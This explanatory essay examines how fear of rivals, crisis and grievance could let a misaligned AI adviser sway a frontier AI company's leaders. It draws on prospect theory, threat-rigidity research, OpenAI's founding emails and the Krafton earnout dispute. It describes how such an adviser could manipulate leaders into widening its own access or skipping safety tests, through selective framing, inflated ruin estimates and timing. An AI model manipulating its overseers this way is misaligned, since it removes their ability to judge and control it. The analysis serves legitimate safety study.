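# How fear of rivals, crisis and grievance could let an AI sway a company's leaders

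## Why a threatened leader may accept a risky plan, and where an AI adviser comes in

A survival argument is a recommendation based on the claim that a company will fail unless its leaders follow it. A race argument is a survival argument in which the danger is a competitor getting ahead. Colleagues, bankers and consultants have long made both arguments to chief executives and boards. AI systems can now make them too, since leaders use these systems to draft plans, compare options and guess what a rival will do next.

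The possibility matters most inside a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies let their own staff use new models, often before any public release, which is called internal deployment. Suppose one of these models is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend and would not endorse. Some of the people who ask it for advice may also decide how much access it has and when the public gets it. An argument that the company's survival is at stake might persuade them to loosen limits they would otherwise have kept.

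The claim has four steps:

1. A leader has authority over an AI system's access or release.
2. The leader comes to feel that the company, or his or her own standing, is under threat.
3. An AI adviser presents a risky action, such as skipping a safety test or giving a model wider permissions, as the only way to survive or to beat a competitor.
4. The leader approves the action.

The adviser may be the system whose limits are in question, or a different one. The claim needs all four steps, and no known case shows a misaligned AI taking a company's leaders through them. The evidence is piecemeal. Most of the research on how people and firms choose under threat predates AI advisers, and it is more divided than the common view that threatened people take bigger risks would suggest.

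### Fear of a rival, crisis and grievance

Management research uses "threat" broadly. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company as it cut its workforce, use it for any outside event or circumstance in which people foresee harm to their vital interests. That definition covers at least three states of mind, and each would give an adviser something different to appeal to.

Fear of a rival concerns the future and depends on facts that the leader mostly cannot see, such as how far along a competitor's unreleased model is. The leader therefore has to rely on somebody's estimates. In *AI 2027*, a published scenario of an AI takeover, the rival is two months behind, and that gap is a large part of the argument for pressing on.

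In a legal or reputational crisis, the damaging facts are often already public, but the leader does not know how a court, a regulator or the public will respond, and usually faces a deadline. The crisis threatens the company's legitimacy as much as its market. George and colleagues (2006) combine two theories to predict how decision-makers respond to such threats. Prospect theory holds that losses can make people take risks, while threat-rigidity theory holds that danger makes organisations more rigid, so the two can lead to opposite predictions.

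Personal grievance differs from a crisis or fear of rivals because the company may be doing well. A leader who feels cheated or humiliated by a partner, a former colleague or a competitor can cite the company's survival as a respectable business reason for doing what he or she already wants to do. In the dispute at the game company Krafton, a chief executive turned to ChatGPT. None of the classic studies described below tests grievance, so the argument for including it is by analogy.

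### Why a threat can make a gamble attractive

The best-known psychological account of risk-taking under loss is prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed. Its central idea is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually where they stand now, and pay less attention to what they will own in the end. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much a gain or loss of size x matters to a typical person:

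v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each further gain or loss matters less, so losing a second 100 hurts less than losing the first. The factor of 2.25 means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

For a leader facing a sure loss of 100, that loss has a value of about −129 on this scale. A 50% chance of losing about 220, with nothing lost otherwise, feels equally bad, so the leader prefers the gamble if the possible loss is smaller than that. At 200, the gamble's average loss is also 100, but its value is about −119, so the leader prefers it to the sure loss. At 215, the leader still prefers the gamble, even though its average loss of 107.5 is larger than the sure loss.

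That distortion is fairly small, but this calculation leaves out the other half of the theory, in which people also misjudge probabilities. Including it makes the effect larger. On Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curves, a sure loss of $100 is as unwelcome as a 64% chance of losing $200, which is an average loss of $128.

The factor of 2.25 doesn't affect this comparison, since it multiplies both sides, but it matters when the reference point moves. Suppose that a rival's launch will cost a company 100 for certain if the company does nothing, and that a risky plan offers even odds of losing nothing or losing 200. Measured from today, both options are losses. The leader values the plan at −119 and doing nothing at −129, and so takes the plan. Now suppose that the leader has already written off the 100. The outcomes in money are the same, but doing nothing now counts as zero, and the plan is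 an even chance of winning 100 back or losing another 100. The leader values the plan at about −36 and turns it down.

A loss frame presents every option as a loss compared with the current situation. An adviser that chooses the frame can push the decision either way without saying anything false, which makes this kind of influence hard to catch by checking facts.

Later researchers have estimated loss aversion at less than 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) collects estimates of 1.31 from studies of financial lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 from consumer brand choice, and reports that a newer, larger meta-analysis by Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer falls between those figures and the original. The reversal in the example still occurs with these lower estimates, because it needs only a factor above 1.

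Tversky and Kahneman's original data are limited evidence about chief executives, because the subjects were 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who chose between hypothetical sums on a computer screen for a flat fee. Still, the pattern was strong. When the gamble carried at least a 50% chance of loss, all 25 mostly preferred it to a sure loss. When the chance of loss was 10% or less, they accepted a sure loss to avoid the gamble in 80% of their choices. Applied to a company, this suggests that a leader who thinks ruin unlikely will want something like insurance, while one who thinks it almost certain will be open to a long shot. Anyone arguing that a company needs a dangerous plan to survive therefore has to make ruin look likely as well as bad.

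Economists have another explanation for desperate bets that doesn't depend on psychology. Take a firm with assets of 100 that owes its creditors 120. If it closes now, the creditors collect 100 and the owners get nothing. Suppose the owners can instead stake everything on a project with a 25% chance of paying 200 and a 75% chance of paying nothing. The firm's expected value falls from 100 to 50. But if the project succeeds, the owners keep 80 after repaying the debt, and if it fails, they are no worse off than if the firm had closed. Their expected return rises from 0 to 20 at the expense of the creditors, whose expected recovery falls from 100 to 30.

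This is gambling for resurrection, a bad bet that makes sense to the decision-maker because they face ruin without it and others bear the loss if it fails. Agliardi's model of an indebted firm has the same structure, with "last resort gambles" that rescue the company if they succeed and make liquidation unavoidable if they fail. The same logic applies without debt, since any leader who expects to be left with nothing has little reason to mind the downside of a long shot. At an AI developer, the people who bear the loss, as creditors do in an indebted firm, could be customers or the general public, who have no contract with the company and no say in its decisions.

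A leader who gambles for resurrection may be calculating correctly. Other leaders make bad bets late because they cannot give up on a failing project. Licht's *My Creditor's Keeper*, a legal study of directors' duties near insolvency, argues that lawmakers should consider this second cause too, because managers tend to continue failing projects without justification. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing course because of what one has already spent on it. An AI adviser could strengthen either motive, but the remedies differ. Making leaders share the losses should discourage calculated gambles but may do little to stop escalation.

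### Why a threat can also make leaders cautious

A second body of research suggests, contrary to the argument so far, that threat makes leaders less likely to gamble. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations react to threat in similar ways. They take in less information through fewer channels, concentrate control in fewer hands higher up the hierarchy, and fall back on the responses they have learned best. This tendency, called threat-rigidity, makes it hard for an organisation even to think of a bold plan, let alone adopt one.

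Staw and his co-authors based the thesis on a review of earlier work and collected no new data. They did not claim that rigidity is always a mistake, as Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out; a familiar response can be the right one when the danger is also familiar. It works less well when the danger is new or very large, as *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues about emergency response. More than forty years later, in a literature review titled *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) still ask researchers to clarify what kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions.

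The organisation theorists March and Shapira offer a way to fit the two bodies of work together. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they concluded that managers' choices depend heavily on which critical target has their attention. Their 1992 model has two such targets: the aspiration level, which is the performance managers think they ought to reach, and the survival point, below which the firm fails. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk the further the firm falls below it, while those who focus on the survival point become more cautious. In this model, a bad year can therefore either increase or reduce risk-taking.

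Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, gave managers from firms in the United States, Canada and Europe a series of choices between options with the same average loss. A typical first question asked them to choose between a sure loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 158 (71%) were risk-seeking.

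For 75 of them the researchers then added ruin. The stakes rose to a sure loss of $10 million against even odds of losing $20 million or nothing, and the instructions warned that a $20 million loss would cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. Before the change, 34 of the 75 were risk-averse; after it, 48 were. (The paper's abstract has 64% of these managers switching to caution. In fact 64% is the share who were cautious once ruin was possible, and many of them had been cautious already.)

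These were hypothetical choices by a non-random sample. They seem to show that managers become cautious when a gamble could ruin the company and a sure loss would keep it alive. A survival argument reverses those options by claiming that the company will die if it stands still and that the gamble is the way out. Laughhunn and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their results do not rule out the idea that survival arguments encourage recklessness. If managers avoid whichever option seems to contain the ruin, the caution that held them back in 1980 would drive them towards the risky plan.

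In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) studied 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, covering 178 company-years. Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand for ships swings widely and a half-used yard is hard to sell. Audia and Greve expected size to matter, because a large firm is far from failing and can survive many bad years.

When returns fell below the firm's own past record, small shipbuilders cut back on expansion, while large ones either did not react or expanded more, depending on the measure. Audia and Greve's estimates for return on equity imply that a shortfall of ten percentage points was associated with about 7% less machinery at the smallest firm (some 540 employees) and about 30% more at the largest, Mitsubishi (78,000 employees). They found only six earlier papers that detected any effect of poor performance on firms' risk-taking. Four of these found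 more risk-taking and two found less.

A frontier developer may be rich in staff and computing power and still depend on the next round of investment, so it is not obvious which kind of shipbuilder it resembles. Another result from the shipbuilding study bears directly on race arguments. Firms' expansion was affected by doing worse than their own past, but not significantly by doing worse than other shipbuilders in the same year. On that evidence, leaders do not automatically treat a rival's success as their own shortfall, and somebody has to persuade them that the rival is the right comparison. But Greve's earlier study of American radio stations, which are much more alike than shipyards, did find strong effects of comparison with peers. AI developers publish scores on the same benchmarks, so they may be closer to the radio stations.

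*Aspirations or survival* provides the most direct support for March and Shapira's idea. It reports four randomised studies of where people direct their attention. In the first, people focused on an aspiration level chose the risky option more often when they were below that level than above it.

Threat-rigidity weakens the simple claim that fear makes leaders bold, but it does less to protect them from a bad adviser and may leave them more exposed to one. In ordinary times, a doubtful forecast has to get past a finance department, a safety team, a board and a few colleagues who are willing to disagree. Under threat, on Staw and colleagues' account, fewer people make the decision and they use less information, so each remaining source counts for more. An AI system that is available at any hour and can produce an analysis in minutes might well still be consulted when most people no longer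 are. This is an inference from the theory, which predates such advisers by decades.

A rigid company does what it has learned to do, which is not necessarily the safe option. If a developer succeeded by releasing products before its competitors, it could fall back on that habit under pressure and release the next one sooner.

### How one estimate can decide the matter

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a leader must either act now on a risky plan or wait. The firm is worth F. The chance of losing it is p if the leader waits and q if the leader acts. Acting also adds a chance r of harm of size H to people outside the firm. The leader gives that harm a weight w, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight.

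Waiting costs the leader pF on average. Acting costs qF + w r H. The leader acts if waiting is the more expensive of the two, which comes to:

(p − q)F > w r H

If F is 100, q is 0.1, r is 0.05, H is 1,000 and w is 1, the right-hand side is 50. If the leader believes that waiting carries a 20% chance of losing the firm, the left-hand side is 10, so the leader waits. If the leader believes the chance is 80%, the left-hand side is 70, so the leader acts. The decision changes at 60%, where the two sides are equal.

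The plan is equally dangerous to outsiders in both cases. Even a leader who counts harm to strangers in full (w = 1) approves a plan with a 1 in 20 chance of a disaster ten times the size of the company because one estimate, p, has changed, so whoever supplies p can decide whether the plan is approved.

Other inputs could also change the leader's choice. The table starts from the cautious case, with p at 0.2, and shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the leader acts.

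| Input | Starting value | The leader acts when it is |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of losing the firm by waiting | 0.2 | above 0.6 |
| q, chance of losing the firm after acting | 0.1 | no value is low enough |
| F, value of the firm | 100 | above 500 |
| r, chance of harm to others | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| H, size of the harm | 1,000 | below 200 |
| w, weight given to the harm | 1 | below 0.2 |

Promising that the plan will work is not enough by itself, because the leader waits even when q is zero. Fear of a rival mainly raises p. Grievance could lower w, if anger leaves less room for concern about others, or raise F, if losing the company would also mean losing to a particular person. The owners in the gambling-for-resurrection example gave no weight to their creditors, so their w was zero. When w is zero, the leader acts as soon as p exceeds q.

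Of these inputs, p, the chance that a competitor will destroy the company within a year, may be the hardest to check. A safety team can run tests that bear on r, but nobody can test p, because it depends on the competitor's secrets and on how customers and investors would respond. The leader may also learn the real answer too late, or never. If the company acts and survives, nobody can observe what would have happened had it waited.

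The illustration simplifies real decisions in two ways. First, March and Shapira found that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates, so changing 20% to 80% in a memo might move a leader less than the arithmetic implies. A vivid account of the company's last day might have more effect, because it shifts attention to the survival point. Second, the inequality allows only two options, while real companies can also delay by a month, run part of the plan, raise money, bring in an outside reviewer or call the rival. An adviser that presents only "act or die" has already done much of the persuading before it gives any numbers.

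### When the race argument is true

An adviser can argue that a company's survival is at stake without manipulating its leader. Companies do lose to competitors, sometimes because they waited. If p really is 0.8, an adviser that reports 0.8 has done its job, and by the same inequality, a leader who refuses to listen is making a mistake.

Manipulation influences people through false or selective information, or through their emotional state, rather than through sound reasons. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) define a manipulation attack as a misaligned system's attempt to sway employees' decisions towards outcomes that benefit the system and harm the employees or their company. They also argue that AI systems could exploit intense competitive pressure to justify bypassing safety protocols.

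A leader who has just opened a memo can more easily inspect how it argues than who will benefit in the end, which the leader cannot yet observe. Sound advice that p is 0.8 gives grounds that others can check, including the evidence against the figure. It weighs the dangers of acting as carefully as those of waiting, and it mentions the options in between. A manipulative case for the same figure might contain only true statements. It could list every sign that the rival is close but omit the rival's delays, measure everything from the company's best quarter, and be timed for the evening of a bad news story.

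A leader can test the argument by giving it to a second reader who is not frightened and has other sources of information, and by seeing whether it is still persuasive a few days later. If the emergency is real, the delay does some harm, and sometimes there is no time for a second opinion. But the harm from waiting a few days is also an estimate, and the leader can ask what it is based on.

An inflated p can also come from a system that is not strategically misaligned. The forecast may simply be bad, or it may reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A leader who writes to a chatbot in a panic about a competitor may get a reply that repeats the same fears in more polished language. A mistaken forecast, a flattering one and a manipulative one can produce identical memos. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how the estimate changes when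 a calmer person asks the same question, and whether it rises when the answer would widen the system's own access.

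## The emails in which OpenAI's founders argued from the race with Google

Between 2015 and 2018, OpenAI's founders discussed by email how to stop Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind, from building the most powerful AI first. One argument based on this race helped to start OpenAI, but a later one, for attaching OpenAI to the carmaker Tesla, failed. AI systems couldn't give useful business advice until years later, so the emails can only show how well-informed people respond when a colleague, rather than an AI, argues this way.

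Four people wrote most of the emails: Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC); Elon Musk, the head of Tesla; Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who had worked at Google; and the engineer Greg Brockman. Some became public as exhibits in Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI published others in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts both sets in date order.

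The emails are a partial record. Each side had reason to pick emails that helped its case, and redactions cover several passages. The founders also settled much by phone or in person. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising but wrote that he would rather not put it in an email.

### The 2015 proposal to start a lab

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay. Musk answered two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

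A month later Altman proposed putting five people in charge: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. They would decide what to do whenever it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, and Musk agreed to everything in the proposal.

Besides a fifth of the votes, Altman stood to gain from YC's role in the plan, since YC would provide the building and pay the researchers partly in its own shares. Musk accepted the race argument, but in November he objected to this role, writing that the lab should be independent of YC and that combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary would muddy people's incentives. The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit the next month.

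The founders soon cited the threat from DeepMind to justify higher spending as well. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff and asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year for everyone. In February 2016, Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits. Musk told him to raise the offers, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind", and added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

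Three days earlier, Musk had given his co-founders a general rule that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". The rule is reasonable for hiring, where overestimating a rival costs some extra salary. It is more dangerous for decisions that are hard to reverse, because anyone who follows it will start out exaggerating the company's chance of losing.

### The 2017 dispute over control

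By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than a nonprofit could easily pay for. Sutskever estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, would require somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman fully agreed and proposed a for-profit company starting in 2018.

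The founders broadly agreed about the threat and the need for money, but not about who would run the new company. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) reports that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and control of the board. It quotes his email of 13 September, in which he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's summary leaves out the end of his sentence, "but this will change quickly", although the post also reproduces the full email. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people and his influence to fall to about 25%.

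Sutskever and Brockman had been uneasy for some time. In late August Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that they seemed to insist only on a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. She thought they would give him nearly full control at first, if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and power passed to a wider group after two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

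On 20 September, the day after they had been weighing their final commitment, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a separate transcription, has the same date and time.) They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

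They used Musk's own race argument against his plan. If losing to Google was so dangerous because one man might control AGI, a plan that could give Musk the same control did little to reduce the danger.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the founders firmly committed to staying. They kept the nonprofit. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk withheld money during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

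### The proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work on AI at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that the count was an imperfect measure because not every company prioritized publishing.

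Musk forwarded the email to the other founders 42 minutes later and wrote that "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said everyone except Google would become irrelevant without immediate and dramatic action. He also warned that if they did not fix things, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and publicly distance himself.

Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course, but he questioned the evidence. He pointed out that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, so it was not trying to increase the number accepted. He reported that investors were very keen to fund OpenAI, which meant it had other ways to grow. He also wrote of the race, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI's pauses in 2026, described in a later section, are one test of that position.

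In his first email that day, Musk proposed a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or possibly both at once. He asked Karpathy what made sense, and Karpathy answered that the most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", with sales of self-driving vehicles paying for the research. At 3:52 the next morning, Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, called it exactly right, and described Tesla as "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

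In less than 14 hours, Musk had gone from two options to one. His new position is the clearest survival argument in the emails, because he presented failure as certain and offered only one remedy. He ran Tesla, the company that would benefit, and the adviser he cited worked there. OpenAI's timeline blurs this sequence. It dates to January Musk's claim that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, but his January email still allowed for expanding OpenAI on its own.

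The merger also offered little, even if the whole forecast was right. Musk wrote that with Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was still small, though not zero. In the inequality from the previous section, p was 1 and q was close to 1.

The published emails include no reply from Sutskever or Brockman to the Tesla proposal. OpenAI says Musk offered a budget of a billion dollars from the start, but the team did not want to work at Tesla and spent the following months looking for other funding. Musk left OpenAI's board that February. In April Altman sent him a draft charter that committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Musk replied that it sounded fine.

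### Musk's forecast of zero

On 26 December 2018 Musk told the founders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". This time he did not ask for control, but he wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately and that even several hundred million would not be enough.

The founders later raised far more money, but they did not get the idea from Musk's email. Zilis had reported in March 2018 that Altman was designing an investment with a capped return. In March 2019 the founders announced OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit's board. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Altman became chief executive and Brockman chairman. Altman was already discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

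Musk gave OpenAI zero chance only if it did not change. It did change, so its later success does not show that his forecast was wrong.

### Why the founders accepted one argument and rejected the other

| Date | Threat claimed | Action proposed | Who would gain control | What the recipients did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Google builds AI first | Start a nonprofit lab | Five people, including Altman and Musk | Musk agreed, then objected to the link with YC |
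| 2017 | Too little money and computing power to compete | Create a for-profit company | Musk, at least at first | Came close to accepting, then refused |
| Early 2018 | Certain failure against Google | Attach OpenAI to Tesla | Musk, through Tesla | Refused and looked for other money |
| December 2018 | No chance of staying relevant without drastic change | Raise billions of dollars a year | Nobody specified | Raised money under Altman and Brockman |

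One explanation is that the recipients resisted once the remedy gave power to the person proposing it. The "Honest Thoughts" email is good evidence for this, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it years before the lawsuit and risked losing their main backer by sending it. They also offered to give up shares and personal control, so the email is hard to read as their own bid for power. Musk's 2015 objection to the YC link also fits.

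But Sutskever and Brockman almost didn't object. They admitted in the email that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control, and that they had been afraid of damaging the relationship. They wrote that they had been ready to ignore the issue, while Altman held firm. Although they took the danger of concentrated power seriously, it still took them weeks to say so plainly.

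The explanation fits the Tesla refusal less well. The only reason OpenAI gives is that its team did not want to work at Tesla. The 2017 email contains a related objection, in a passage about buying a chip company through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. That is a worry about what Tesla would want from OpenAI, as well as about Musk.

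Money is another possible explanation. In 2015 Altman asked Musk for little more than a conversation, and the founders could have closed a small lab if the project had gone badly. Joining Tesla would have been much harder to undo, and by then Brockman believed that other investors were available. The people who were told that Tesla was the only path therefore had specific reasons to doubt it.

The founders had also come to trust one another less. Musk had already withdrawn funding once, and in his January email he threatened to pull back again. Sutskever and Brockman might have accepted the same merger from someone they trusted more. They had doubts about Altman too, and in the 2017 email they asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Eighteen months later he was chief executive of the new company.

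That outcome suggests a less flattering explanation: people accept the version of a race argument that leaves them in charge. Altman's 2015 plan gave Musk a seat. The Tesla proposal would have put Sutskever and Brockman under Musk's company, while the 2019 structure put Altman and Brockman at the top. We cannot tell these explanations apart from four exchanges among the same few people. Concern about control seems to explain most of the 2017 refusal, but money and trust probably mattered as much in the Tesla refusal.

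### The adviser's own gain as a warning sign

A leader who hears a race argument can ask who would gain power if the company acted on it. If the person making the argument would, the leader has reason to check the claim independently, as Brockman did when he questioned the paper count and pointed to other investors. The argument may still be true. Musk would have gained from the Tesla merger, and he was right that OpenAI needed billions.

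This check would probably work less well on an AI adviser. Musk's gain was easy to see, because he asked for shares, board seats and a title. A misaligned system might gain from something that looks minor, such as wider permissions or an earlier release, in a plan that seems mainly to benefit the leader. If people do examine arguments less closely when those arguments leave them in charge, many would accept such a plan. A reviewer would need to ask which AI systems would get more access or less oversight under the plan, including any that helped to write it.

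When Musk forwarded Karpathy's email on the Tesla proposal, he presented the conclusion as one that both men had reached, although Karpathy worked for him. Leaders could likewise cite an AI system's agreement as if it were an independent opinion.

### How the two sides describe it now

In later accounts, both sides expressed grievances. In October 2022 Musk wrote to Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion after he had provided almost all of its early funding, and called it "a bait and switch". OpenAI puts his contribution at less than $45 million, against more than $90 million from other donors. Musk founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. OpenAI's response combined a legal defence with a complaint about a man who "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us".

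A federal jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, finding that he had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that the nine jurors agreed unanimously in less than two hours, and that the judge accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the case. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) explains that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

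Afterwards Musk still accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor and to overcome "a long history of very bad predictions". But The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers had told the court the company needed to restructure to compete in the expensive race with Google DeepMind. Musk had made a similar argument in 2018, but now it benefited OpenAI's current leaders.

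Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, but it is unclear whether he has filed. xAI's July appeal to the same court is in a separate case about trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

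Although the emails have gaps, they are better evidence about these arguments than either side's later account, because the people who wrote them did not yet know who would win. Musk now describes OpenAI's for-profit arm as theft, but in 2017 he wanted to run one. In January 2018 Brockman agreed with Musk that OpenAI had to change course, though the company now ridicules Musk's predictions.

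## Krafton's chief executive and ChatGPT

In June 2025 Changhan Kim, the chief executive of the South Korean game publisher Krafton, wanted to avoid a large payment to the sellers of a studio the company had bought. He asked his colleagues and ChatGPT for advice. The sellers' representative, Fortis Advisors, later sued, and the trial made part of the chatbot's advice public. The fullest account of the dispute is Vice Chancellor Will's ruling in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026) for the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest American company cases.

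### The purchase and the earnout

Krafton bought the studio, Unknown Worlds, for $500 million in October 2021. The studio was best known for *Subnautica*, a game in which players try to survive in an alien ocean. Krafton also promised an earnout, a later payment based on the studio's revenue, of up to $250 million. It would owe nothing on the first $69.8 million of revenue and $3.12 for every dollar above that, up to the cap. Only revenue from the studio's best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025 counted, although the sellers could extend the deadline by six months.

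These terms gave Krafton a reason to prefer late sales. Above the threshold, each dollar of revenue that arrived before the deadline added more than three dollars to the earnout, while later revenue added nothing. The contract protected the sellers by leaving control of the studio, including its release dates, to founders Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire and to Ted Gill, who ran the business side and later became the studio's chief executive. The three kept that control as long as any one of them worked there, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud.

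By May 2025 the studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* on 14 August in "early access", which means selling an unfinished game to players whose comments help improve it. Krafton's finance team forecast sales of more than 1.67 million copies by the fourth quarter. That would produce an earnout of $191.8 million in the base case and $242.2 million in the best case.

Under the formula, the base case implies about $131 million of qualifying revenue, so Krafton would have paid the sellers more than the studio took in over those four quarters. Krafton's own analysis valued the studio at only about $93.5 million, so Kim's complaint about the price was understandable. But Krafton would owe the payment only if the studio did well, and nothing in Will's findings suggests that the payment threatened Krafton's survival.

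### Kim's grievance

Kim had led the purchase. On 20 May he told Cleveland that paying the earnout could reduce the studio's book value and that he would have to answer for it. He asked whether there was any need to rush the release.

By 1 June the complaint had become more personal. Kim wrote to Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, that the contract was a bad deal and that "we keep being the fool even afterward". He told her it wasn't about the money, that it felt awful to be taken advantage of, and that he would have felt differently if Cleveland had shown "even a hint of remorse".

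Kim then recast his grievance, a matter of pride, as a legal reason to resist. He wrote that for a registered director, being a "pushover" would even amount to a breach of fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the company's interests. He was also comparing the payment with what the studio was worth to Krafton, so he was already thinking in terms of loss before ChatGPT's first recorded answer.

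The sellers' lawyers alleged in a brief that Kim feared for his job as chief executive, according to PC Gamer's *Krafton CEO allegedly asked ChatGPT to help him find a way out*. Will accepted that Kim feared being seen as a pushover, but she did not repeat the claim about his job.

Several colleagues gave Kim reasons to let the release go ahead. At a review on 27 May, some Krafton executives called the game "not ready", but Krafton's creative director favoured releasing it within the year. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay. Park told Kim the game was not in such bad shape, which could matter in a lawsuit. She thought Cleveland had become negligent, but she did not think the studio's managers had deliberately deceived Krafton.

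### From Park's warning to the dismissals

Kim was already considering firing the three. On 2 June Park warned him in a Slack message that Krafton would probably owe the earnout even if it dismissed them for cause. She wrote that Krafton would gain little except "punishment" and might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

Kim turned to ChatGPT, then told Park it was now starting to answer that the earnout would be hard to cancel. If so, he wrote, the contract meant Krafton could "only be dragged around". He asked her to contact the legal department and call him.

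Other accounts differ on who advised Kim. In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger attribute the 2 June warning to Krafton's legal team, but it came from Park. Fortune (2026) reports that Kim bypassed his lawyers, although he had brought the legal department into the discussion by the end of May. Kim testified that he had consulted the legal, finance, corporate and public relations teams. According to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT*, he said he used the chatbot to get faster answers, "just like Google search".

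Fortune also reports that Kim refused to accept ChatGPT's answer and pushed until it produced a plan. That may well be true, but Will made no finding about what Kim typed next. She found that ChatGPT suggested an internal task force and that Kim set one up, called Project X, to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. On 4 June Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations, circulated a list of next steps after talking to Kim. Meanwhile, Gill complained to Kim that Krafton had stopped responding about the launch, and got no reply.

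Around this time, Kim asked ChatGPT what to do if the two sides could not agree. It wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim sent to Yoon. The strategy covered how to present the dispute to the public, gain control of the game's release, prepare for a legal fight and keep the studio's staff. It recommended combining pressure with incentives.

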